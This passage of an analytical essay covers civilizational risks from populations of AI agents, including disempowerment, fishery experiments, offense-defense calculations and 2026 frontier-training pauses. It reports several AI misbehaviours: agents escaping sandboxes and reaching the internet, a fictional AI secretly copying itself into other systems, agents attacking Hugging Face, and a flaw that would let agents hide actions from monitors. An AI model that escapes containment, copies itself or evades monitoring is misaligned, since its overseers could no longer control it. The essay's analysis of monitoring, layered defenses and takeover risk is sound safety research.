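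Governments also depend on people for taxes, labor and military service, so even autocratic rulers have had a reason to educate their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as countries where this education helped lead to democracy. A state that got most of its money from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Culture has a similar safeguard, because a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems could spread by themselves might survive however much it harmed people.

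Losses in one area could lead to losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would let them replace more workers. Employers would also stop training people for jobs they expected to automate. Kulveit and colleagues think that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. They do not assume that AI systems seek power or suddenly become much more capable, but according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, they do assume uninterrupted technological progress.

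According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. Each team member would have a good reason to use the assistant, even if everyone doing so made people less necessary.

This has the structure of a Type-2b vulnerability. An employer who replaces one worker with AI gains a little and slightly weakens everyone's influence. It is less clear whether the result would be as bad as the devastation Bostrom has in mind. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose most of their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food and other necessities. In the relative case, GDP could soar and nobody would have to die, so it would not meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation. It might still count under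 the version of his hypothesis concerned with existential catastrophe, which includes both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

### Whether owners would lose control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, may make the strongest reply. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own companies, land and computers. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If they did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. A person could also compete without supervising anything by letting her AI invest for her and keeping the proceeds. So people could lose control of daily decisions and still keep their wealth.

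The notes also argue that political leaders and the heads of AI companies are unlikely to let themselves be pushed aside. Only a few dozen people would have to coordinate, and their AI advisers could tell them honestly where events were heading. They would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish the others for breaking an agreement. The notes conclude that if AI systems are aligned, competition is much more likely to concentrate power in a few people than to disempower everyone. They estimate that the disempowerment of all humans despite alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

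This reply is more reassuring about the powerful few than about everyone else, since most people own little capital. It also depends on ownership continuing to give people control. The British tax authority, for example, collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. But British kings lost that power partly through civil war and revolution, which suggests that people who hold power will fight to keep it if they see the threat.

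Most people might choose not to hear truthful advice about the dangers of AI, even when it is available. To make the best case for the theory it criticizes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for customers. People who hand more control to AI get ahead of their neighbors, adopt beliefs that justify doing so, and prefer AI products that play down the danger. Those who want the truth can still buy more honest systems, but they are less eager to start AI companies, and their share of the economy shrinks.

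Gradual change at least gives people time to react. According to the notes, we will understand the problem much better once it begins, and will have better AI to help solve it. This is a good reason not to settle on detailed remedies now, but a weaker reason to put off all action, because people may have less power to change course by the time they are convinced there is a problem.

### Making agreements cheap

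AI agents could also make Type-2b harms easier to prevent. Billions of people don't negotiate over pollution partly because negotiating takes so much time. If everyone had an agent informed of their preferences, the agents could negotiate constantly and check whether others were keeping their promises.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, the agreement would not have to include everyone. If 60 percent of people gave up the saving as promised, the other 40 percent could take it without causing devastation. The contract could be written to take effect only once enough people had signed, so nobody would make a pointless sacrifice. Agents can make such an agreement easy to negotiate, but everyone would still prefer to be among the 40 percent, so people might not sign. Somebody would also have to punish those who broke their word.

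A population that runs on a few models has a simpler solution. In the earlier example, the two developers could prevent the disaster by agreeing to make their agents refuse the saving. Neither would lose customers to the other, although a third developer could enter the market and offer the saving again. Competition law might also prevent this, since an agreement between rivals to offer customers a worse deal looks much like a cartel. The suspicion would be reasonable, because the ease of agreement that lets agents protect the climate would also let them raise prices together.

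Easier bargaining also does little for people who have nothing to offer. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses bargaining theory to argue that people and AI systems would not remain partners if the AI became far more capable. It gives three reasons the partnership might last: people may stay necessary, AI may stay under their control, or AI may care about them. If people are no longer necessary, the outcome depends on how well developers and governments control AI and on what AI systems value. Faithful agents could still bargain for the people they represent, but a person without property or political power would have a weak position however skilled the agent was.

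### Agents that share a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether language-model agents can look after a shared resource. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents secretly choose how much to catch, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

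With a full lake, the agents can take 10 tons each every month forever, because the 50 tons left over grow back to 100. If each takes just 2 tons more, the lake falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the agents empty it in the third. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

The resource lasted the full 12 months in 53.3 percent of runs with GPT-4o, the highest rate among the 15 models. The rate was 46.7 percent with Claude 3 Opus and 6.7 percent with GPT-4. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never made the resource last that long, and most of these used it up in about a month. Talking reduced overuse by 21 percent.

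Piatti and colleagues also gave a group of four GPT-4o agents three months to learn to cooperate, then added a selfish newcomer. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, or from eight of 15 runs to five of 15, which could easily be chance. But average earnings fell by almost half. In at least one run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Many of the failures seem to have come from poor foresight more than from greed. Piatti and colleagues found that groups lasted significantly longer when the instructions asked the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The researchers describe this as a form of moral reasoning. But *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reports that the added instruction also told the agents exactly how much they could take before the resource would shrink. The improvement may have come partly from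 doing this arithmetic for them. If so, more capable models should do better without that help.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents make their own laws. In this version of the fishery, each of the five agents needs seven units of fish per round and starves if its catch and savings run out. The agents write laws as short computer programs, which can limit catches, fine offenders, share out savings or expel a member. A law takes effect if a majority votes for it. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and ran each model five times in each condition.

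| Condition | Runs that lasted 12 rounds with no starvation |
|---|---|
| Plenty of fish, no laws | 52.5% |
| Plenty of fish, laws | 75.0% |
| Barely enough fish, with or without laws | 5.0% |
| Too few fish, no laws | 0% |
| Too few fish, laws | 2.5% |
| Too few fish, laws and extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Too few fish, laws and a shared reserve | 27.5% |
| Too few fish, one agent makes the laws | 15.0% |

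Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When fish were scarce, laws made almost no difference. Expelled members do not count as starved, so a run in the table can count as a success even if the group expelled some of its members. All 11 successes with extended reasoning involved expulsions. When groups had a reserve of 100 units to share, 11 succeeded, and 10 of those kept all five members.

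The agents often proposed to expel someone but seldom agreed to it. Laws that would visibly expel a named member passed only 1.6 percent of the time. Rehm then had agents vote on different versions of a single law. It passed 8 percent of the time when the preview named the agent it would expel at once, and 55 percent when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no victim. He considers voting the main obstacle to saving the fishery. But a single agent that could pass any law without a vote succeeded in only 15 percent of runs, so voting can't have been the only obstacle.

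These results give reason for both hope and worry about larger populations. Agents can write and follow rules for a shared resource, and a reserve helps them avoid cruel choices. But they were much more willing to approve a harmful rule when they could not see whom it would hurt. If agents running an economy behaved the same way, they might agree on rules that protected their principals at the expense of people with no agent to represent them.

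A real Type-2b harm would also be harder to prevent. Each agent in the fishery controls a fifth of the catch and can see what the others take, so its restraint makes an obvious difference. In a population of billions, an agent with perfect foresight would predict that its own restraint would change nothing. Better reasoning might therefore stop the agents from overfishing without preventing the kind of harm Bostrom describes.

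Coordinated agents with unintended goals might be very good at protecting what they all needed, such as the electricity supply, but they would have no such reason to protect the air or farmland. They could therefore cause a Type-2b disaster for people even if they solved every problem they shared with each other.

### Accidents that everyone agreed to risk

A Type-0 vulnerability needs no conflict of interest. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. The first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed this.

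The calculations for the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb were less reliable. Its designers predicted a yield of at most 8 megatons, but it exploded with 15, about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They had wrongly discounted the lithium-7, which contributed more energy than the lithium-6 they were relying on. Radioactive fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about igniting the atmosphere.

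In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment destroys the Earth. He thinks a hidden flaw in the risk calculations would be a far likelier explanation than extraordinarily bad luck. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the analysis's estimate.

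If developers race to launch AI they know is risky and cause a disaster, the disaster is Type-2a, because they would have waited if they could have trusted one another. If instead they all agreed that a system was safe, launched it together and turned out to be wrong, the disaster would be Type-0. An agreement to stop racing would prevent the first disaster but not the second.

### Whether many checkers would find the mistake

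AI agents could make overlooked errors less likely by making checking cheap. A laboratory that can afford two human reviewers might afford thousands of AI reviewers. But different models tend to make the same mistakes, and copies of one model are even more likely to do so.

Suppose 5 percent of errors are ones that no copy will ever find, and each copy independently finds 80 percent of the rest. One copy misses 24 percent of all errors. Five copies miss just over 5 percent, and a million copies still miss 5 percent. Two independent human reviewers who each find 80 percent of all errors would miss only 4 percent. Adding copies is therefore very useful at first, but after the first few, it is better to add a different kind of reviewer.

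Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness*, an essay on groups of similar agents, points out that a shared failure can look exactly like real agreement. Every agent reaches the same wrong conclusion with high confidence and none reports a problem, so people may not notice the failure. A laboratory might go ahead with an experiment because a million agents approved it, when it would have postponed the experiment if only two people had checked it.

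Using several different models as reviewers would help if their errors were independent enough. If five such models each had a 20 percent chance of missing a fatal flaw, all five would miss it only about once in 3,000 cases. A rule that let any one of them stop a project would then be very safe. But if each model wrongly objected to 5 percent of safe projects, the rule would stop about 23 percent of them. Developers would be tempted to ignore the objections, especially if a rival was close behind.

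Recalculation also cannot catch some errors. The Castle Bravo designers had a false belief about lithium-7, and reviewers who shared it could not have found the mistake by repeating the calculation. Somebody needed to question the assumption and measure how lithium-7 behaved. AI agents could help by listing the assumptions behind a calculation and suggesting experiments to test them, but agents that learned from the same textbooks might all take the false assumption for granted and leave it off the list.

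## Whether defending AI agents can hold off attacking ones

Guarding against an attack is harder for AI agents than checking a calculation, because an attacker can adapt to their defenses. If agents could defend well enough, they could provide the affordable protection that closes a vulnerability. Bostrom writes that where no such protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable unless people lose the dangerous capability.

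The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or survive an attack. Some people expect a majority of well-behaved agents to restrain a harmful minority. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, has argued that good AI will stop bad AI. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* claims that humanity can survive even an unaligned superintelligence, though the essay omits caveats by design.

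### Why a majority may not be enough

Suppose a population of one million agents includes 10,000 harmful ones, so the well-behaved agents outnumber them 99 to 1. If the well-behaved agents have to guard 1,000 targets equally, each target gets 990 guards, and the harmful agents can gather at one target and outnumber its guards ten to one. The majority can use its numerical advantage only if it learns where the attack will come and gets there in time.

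Most well-behaved agents would also be busy with other work. An agent that does a shop's accounts isn't defending against attackers, and it may not be allowed to interfere with another agent even if it sees something suspicious. The OpenAI agent that declined to join the attack on Hugging Face, for example, did not stop the others.

### Two calculations

Suppose that a successful attack in any one of five domains, such as biology or hacking, is enough to cause a catastrophe, and that each domain's defense has a 95 percent chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, so even very good defenses leave almost a one-in-four chance of catastrophe.

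Defenders with poor monitoring can still catch most attacks that take many steps. If an attack takes ten steps and defenders have only a 10 percent chance of detecting each step, they have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of detecting the attack at some point.

Both calculations are correct, and a real conflict could require defenders to succeed in every domain and attackers to get through every step. If attackers try all five domains and each attempt takes ten steps, defenders with a 10 percent chance of detecting each step would catch all five attempts only 12 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of catching the attempt in each domain, they would have to detect 26 percent of steps.

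The results also depend on the number of attempts, whether failures are independent, and how much of the attack happens before it causes harm.

| Assumptions | All five domains hold | Every ten-step attack is caught |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, independent failures | 77% | 65% |
| Ten independent attempts | 8% | 1% |
| One attempt, failures always occur together | 95% | 10% |
| One attempt, harm begins at the fourth step | does not apply | 27% |

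Repeated attempts are bad for the defender both when the attacker needs to beat only one of several defenses and when it must complete several steps undetected. Correlated failures help the defender in the first case, because five defenses that always fail together give the attacker one chance instead of five. They hurt the defender in the second, because a monitor that misses the first of ten steps will then miss the other nine. Monitors that are copies of one model could have this weakness, just as copied reviewers can all miss the same error.

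Detecting an attack helps only if defenders still have time to stop it. If shutting down a ten-step attack takes as long as three of its steps, defenders have to notice it within the first seven, which they do 52 percent of the time. If the attacking agents finish all ten steps in a minute, people might have no time to respond. Defenders could let their own agents respond without human approval, but a false alarm could then lead those agents to shut down something important, such as a hospital's computers.

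Large numbers of agents can help defenders handle false alarms. If a population takes a billion harmless steps a day and monitors wrongly flag one in 10,000, they raise 100,000 false alarms a day. At a minute each, checking them would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts, or about 70 agents working around the clock. With agents checking alarms, defenders could use more sensitive monitors despite the extra false alarms.

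### The single domain theorem

Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, ask whether AI that reliably serves its owners could stop hostile AI capable of taking over the world. Their "single domain theorem" is that defense fails if attackers can win in even one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. For example, even if defenses against pathogens were excellent, an AI might escape from its training environment, persuade someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fire the weapon once and threaten to fire it again.

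The theorem is close to a restatement of its premise, so the disagreement is over which domains are sufficient. A deadly enough pathogen might be sufficient by itself, while stealing money from banks probably wouldn't be. The theorem also doesn't rule out strong defenses within a domain. Otto and SammyDMartin recommend a "Swiss cheese" defense of several imperfect layers with holes in different places. In their fictional example, a logistics AI passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself into other companies' systems. Network monitors detect the unusual traffic, and people isolate the AI before it can do serious harm. The example illustrates how later layers could make up for a failed first one, but it isn't evidence that they would.

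Otto and SammyDMartin also argue that defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to obey the law. A hostile AI can break into servers and pay people with stolen money. A private security company's AI can protect its clients' computers but is allowed to do little outside them. A police AI has to wait for a crime and can't act abroad. An army's AI could act abroad, but the other country might treat this as an act of war. If an AI could take over by legal means, such as persuasion, the police would have no grounds to stop it. The AI's owner might also refuse to shut it down, since some owners may want their AI to take over.

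Defenders also benefit from obeying the law, because they can work openly with governments, hire staff and buy computers, while a criminal AI has to avoid attention. Governments could also give defenders more powers, though those powers could threaten citizens. Otto and SammyDMartin conclude that the overall balance is uncertain, and that a world of many AI systems could face an existential threat even if each system did what its owner wanted.

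### The attacker's dilemma

In 2009 the security writer Richard Bejtlich pointed out that an intruder has to avoid leaving any trace the defender might notice. This reverses the common saying that a defender has to succeed every time while an attacker has to succeed only once. Others call the intruder's problem the attacker's dilemma, and the ten-step calculation is a simple version of it. Large attacks are especially hard to hide because they leave more traces and involve more participants who could expose them.

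Attackers who expect to be caught may not try. Let c be the chance of getting caught, G the attacker's gain from success and L its loss if caught. Attacking pays only if

(1 − c)G > cL.

If an attacker has a 65 percent chance of being caught, its gain from success has to be about 1.9 times its loss from being caught for the attack to break even on average, and at 90 percent the gain has to be nine times the loss. Monitoring can therefore prevent attacks that it would not have caught.

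Bostrom argues that if a technology is destructive enough, deterrence is inadequate even when every perpetrator is certain to be caught, because some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", will accept any punishment. If 1,000 such people each attempted a ten-step attack, about 350 would succeed, and with a pathogen that kills billions, one success would be enough. Defenders would have to catch these attackers before they succeeded.

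A misaligned agent may be hard to deter if it has little to lose because its session is about to end or it expects its developer to shut it down. Deterrence should work better on states and on agents with long-term goals and something to lose, though fear can also push a state to strike first.

The attacker's dilemma may not apply to the hidden system in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, which grows stronger before it attacks. Its author, Seth Herd, objects that the dilemma assumes defenders can survive the attack, punish whoever was responsible, and monitor everywhere attackers could prepare, and that superintelligence would break these assumptions. A superintelligent system might invent a weapon nobody had foreseen, or build factories underground or in space. It would also need no human accomplices, who might talk.

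Hiding matters because a small hidden force can grow. Suppose a hidden system starts with 1 percent of the defenders' resources and doubles its own every year, while the defenders' double every ten years. It would catch up in a little over seven years. Today's agents can't grow like this, because they depend on computers, electricity and factories that people run. The attacker's dilemma is therefore more reassuring about agents that need human infrastructure than about superintelligent systems with industries of their own.

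### Layers against many attackers

An attacker with many agents can make many different attempts. Older automated attacks were mostly copies of one technique, so a defense that stopped one would usually stop all of them. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks what happens if AI makes each attempt different. If there are n layers of defense, each layer fails with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is

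1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

With ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 0.1 percent. A defender facing a million attempts, 200,000 times as many, would need only 25 layers to keep the chance that low, which is two and a half times the original number.

Lohn also considers attackers that learn. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defenses. Each defense takes an average of 20 attempts to break and then stays broken for that attacker, but every attempt carries a 5 percent risk of detection. The chance that at least one attacker gets through undetected is less than 5 percent. Doubling the number of defenses would reduce that chance to around one in 100 million.

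These results are encouraging, but AI agents may not behave as the model assumes. Lohn expects attackers to share little because defenders might be listening. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages during their attack, and agents in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Agents that share what they learn can start where others stopped, unless defenders have repaired the damage. But the model also leaves out an advantage for defenders, since a repair prompted by one attacker blocks the rest.

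The layers also have to fail independently. If they all rely on copies of one model, a single trick might get past them all. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that such a trick exists. If it does, one of 100,000 inventive attackers would probably find it, so the risk of a breach would stay near 1 percent however many layers the defender added.

Lohn's results depend especially on how fast attackers are relative to defenders. In another version of his model, each layer only delays an attacker while defenders look for it. With ten layers, if detection takes on average as long as getting past a layer, one attack has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of success. If attackers become twice as fast and defenders do not, the chance rises to about 1 in 150. If both become twice as fast, each attack's chance stays the same, but attackers have time for more attempts. Defenders can also slow attackers down,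 for instance by requiring human approval for risky actions.

### When both sides spend more

Cheap agents would let both attackers and defenders do more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that when both sides increase their effort equally, the increase often helps attackers at first and defenders later. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

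Their model of software illustrates the pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the attacker and defender each find flaws at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If each side finds 10, the attacker will on average have 9 that the defender has missed. If each finds 50, the attacker will have 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker will again have 9, and if the defender finds all 100, the attacker will have none.

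A border wall works similarly, because attackers can go around one that covers only half the border. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940. Cost was apparently an important reason France had not extended them, so greater spending on both sides might have favored France.

The pattern appears when four conditions hold:

- Full protection at any one point stops attacks there.
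- The defender can eventually protect every point.
- Before that, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but does real damage if it succeeds at one.

Missile defense probably does not meet the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and half the interceptors miss, 5 of 10 missiles get through, and so do 50 of 100. The ship could not surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in one another's way. Drones that can hover and coordinate might come closer to forming one, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think large defensive swarms could eventually have the advantage.

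### Software and cyberattacks

In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue that offensive uses of AI are often easier than defensive ones, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. But they add that the same AI system can favor attackers in one domain and defenders in another.

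*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. One argument for attackers is that they need to succeed only once, and one for defenders is that attackers must get past every defense. Attackers can also choose their targets and timing, while defenders have to keep their systems running. But defenders design those systems and can monitor what happens inside them. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will help attackers or defenders.

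Large numbers of agents could help defenders most by finding and fixing software flaws. A program has a finite number of flaws, and copies of an agent can divide the search among themselves. Correlated behavior helps defenders here. If both sides in Garfinkel and Dafoe's example find the same 50 flaws because they use the same model, the attacker will have none left to exploit once the defender has fixed them. A developer could therefore protect people by giving defenders a new model before anyone else. Defenders would lose this advantage if attackers got the model first, or if agents wrote flawed new software faster than other agents could check it.

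After defenders find a flaw, every affected organization still has to fix it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that a balance favoring defense over attack helps only the organizations that invest in defense. If 95 percent of 10,000 organizations install a repair promptly, 500 remain exposed, and attackers can learn from the published repair that there is a flaw to look for. This would be a nuisance if the 500 were shops but could be disastrous if they were power and water companies.

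The incidents of July 2026 had mixed results for defenders. OpenAI failed to keep its agents isolated from one another. In the AI Security Institute's exercise, a human maintainer refused an agent's malicious code after earlier defenses had failed. Neither incident tested defending agents against attacking ones.

It is also unclear whether hacking by itself could devastate civilization. Lohn notes that many people consider the effects of past cyberattacks small and reversible, and that such attacks played a fairly limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The greater danger is that a cyberattack could cause a disaster in another domain, for example by disabling systems that detect pathogens.

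### Pathogens and vaccines

Defenders are probably worse off in biology than in cyber. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Otto and SammyDMartin rate biology as strongly favoring attackers and cyber as moderately favoring them, though they call their ratings speculative.

Time is the main difficulty. If infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed them, an outbreak of 100 cases would reach a billion in about 70 days. In 2020, the first COVID-19 vaccines reached the British public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Researchers had designed some of the vaccines within days, and most of the rest of the time went into testing and manufacturing. A million agents could suggest many more designs, but they couldn't make the body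 respond to a vaccine any faster.

Slow laboratory work delays attackers as well as defenders, but an attacker needs only one working pathogen, while defenders may need billions of doses. Even a better model might not make up for this disadvantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

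Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future research, but their conditions suggest which defenses would improve most with more spending. A vaccine protects only against the pathogens it matches, so defenders can't prepare one for every pathogen an attacker might choose. Masks and filtered air work against many airborne pathogens. If they slowed the outbreak so that cases doubled every six days, it would take 140 days to reach a billion cases.

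Agents could also look for unusual patterns in hospital records and sewage samples. Detecting the outbreak at 100 cases instead of 10,000 would gain about 20 days. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop some attacks before anyone is infected, which matters more than a fast response when a single release could kill billions.

### Putting protection first

Societies can try to improve the balance between defense and attack by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, it is better for a defense to arrive before the weapon it protects against. If that is impossible, a shorter gap between them leaves less time for an attack.

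Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar proposal in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it "d/acc", where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defense easier, such as protection against pathogens and more secure software. Part of the appeal is that good defenses protect people without anyone having to decide who can be trusted with power over everyone else. A population of agents serving many different principals could then be fairly safe even if some of the principals were hostile.

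Bostrom warns that this approach cannot by itself solve a vulnerability in which destruction stays much easier than protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developing AI to counter AI-enabled threats may also speed up offensive capabilities. An agent that finds software flaws so that people can fix them could also find flaws for an attacker to exploit.

Air filters are a safer investment because they are almost useless as weapons. Agents might design cheaper filters, but people or robots would still have to make them and install them in millions of buildings, preferably before an outbreak began.

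## Slowing development and training agents' motives

Installing air filters in millions of buildings would take years, so it matters how soon somebody invents a pathogen that makes them necessary. Societies could try to delay that invention, or to ensure that nobody who has the pathogen wants to release it. These approaches correspond to restricting technological development and changing the range of motives, two of Bostrom's four stabilizers. Bostrom argues that both have limited promise, but he was considering human inventors and human motives.

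### Which inventions to give up

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology. Because he counts ideas and institutional designs as technology, a complete halt would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing things. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that the permanent stagnation it would cause would itself be an existential catastrophe.

He does favor giving up particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. If bomb material took less energy or a smaller plant to make, more countries could make it, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He also advises against developing forms of geoengineering that would let one person drastically alter the climate, and urges caution about speeding up work on DNA synthesis machines. He wants faster work on protective technologies, such as better ways to detect outbreaks and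 secret weapons programs.

This advice makes no sense in the original urn, where nobody can tell a ball's color before drawing it. Bostrom therefore revises the metaphor. The balls now have textures correlated with their colors, which give people clues before they draw. Elastic bands connect some of the balls, so pulling one out drags others along. The urn is shaped like a tube, because some inventions have to come before others. A crowd of prospectors reaches in instead of one careful hand, which makes restraint difficult because any ball one prospector leaves behind can be drawn by another.

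A ball's color can also depend on which balls people have already drawn. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) points out that long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective missile shield comes first. But he also describes "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against whatever else people had invented. His examples include a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he finds implausible, and self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop, which he takes more seriously. The only protection against a dominant recipe may be to avoid the branches of science that lead to it.

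### What AI researchers do to the urn

AI agents that did research would increase the number of discoveries made each year. Dangerous discoveries would come closer together, and the faster pace could change whether a weapon or the defense against it is invented first. Any given discovery would be no more likely to destroy civilization by default.

Suppose a weapon needs ten years of research, while the defense against it needs four years of research and three years of manufacturing and installation. If work on both starts today, the defense is ready three years before the weapon. If AI doubles the speed of research but not of manufacturing or installation, both arrive after five years. If AI makes research five times faster, the weapon arrives after two years and the defense after almost four.

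Nielsen expects superintelligent AI to speed up discovery greatly, though he takes seriously the objection that intelligence is not the only bottleneck. Science also requires observing many facts, sometimes over long periods. Robots could collect data faster than people, but he expects new bottlenecks to appear.

AI researchers might also be better at predicting which projects would lead to a black ball. Suppose research becomes ten times faster, but an agent checks every project beforehand and recognizes 90 percent of the dangerous ones. If laboratories abandon every project the agent flags, they will draw black balls as often as before. If a fifth of the laboratories skip the check, black balls will be drawn 2.8 times as often.

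False alarms would tempt laboratories to skip the agent's check. If one project in 10,000 leads to a black ball and the agent wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless projects, it will flag at least about 500 harmless projects for each black ball it catches. An accurate warning could also be dangerous. Nielsen mentions an experiment that accidentally made mousepox far more lethal. It led to concern that a similar change might work in human smallpox. An agent that predicted this result would have prevented the accident, but its explanation would have told people how to make the virus deadlier.

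### How much AI speeds up research today

Most of the evidence comes from AI research, and much of it from the companies that sell AI. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its internal repositories as of May 2026. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, though Fudan cautions that lines of code are not the same as productivity.

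METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a more independent estimate after spending about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

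Employees who used the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. But it was unclear whether overall progress had even doubled, so they may have overestimated the benefit, or AI may have sped up tasks that were not holding research back. In Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR nevertheless saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

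Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's researchers also disagreed about some of the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The result depends partly on models Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the acceleration but acknowledges that the public models alone would fit a sudden jump from one model, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged.

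McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what drives the speedup would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. This is a mild version of the problem Szilard faces in "easy nukes", where he could not explain why physicists should keep quiet without spreading the secret.

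The figure of 1.9 measures progress on well-specified tasks at one AI company, where many experiments need only computers. It does not estimate how much faster people are drawing balls from the whole urn. A biologist who has to wait for cells to grow would probably gain less. But better AI models could later speed up biology too, so faster AI research is an early sign of what might happen in other fields.

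### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work on their most advanced models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

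OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped both internal use of its frontier models and reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. It resumed training on October 1, eleven days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

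The decision to resume rested largely on OpenAI's own judgment. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

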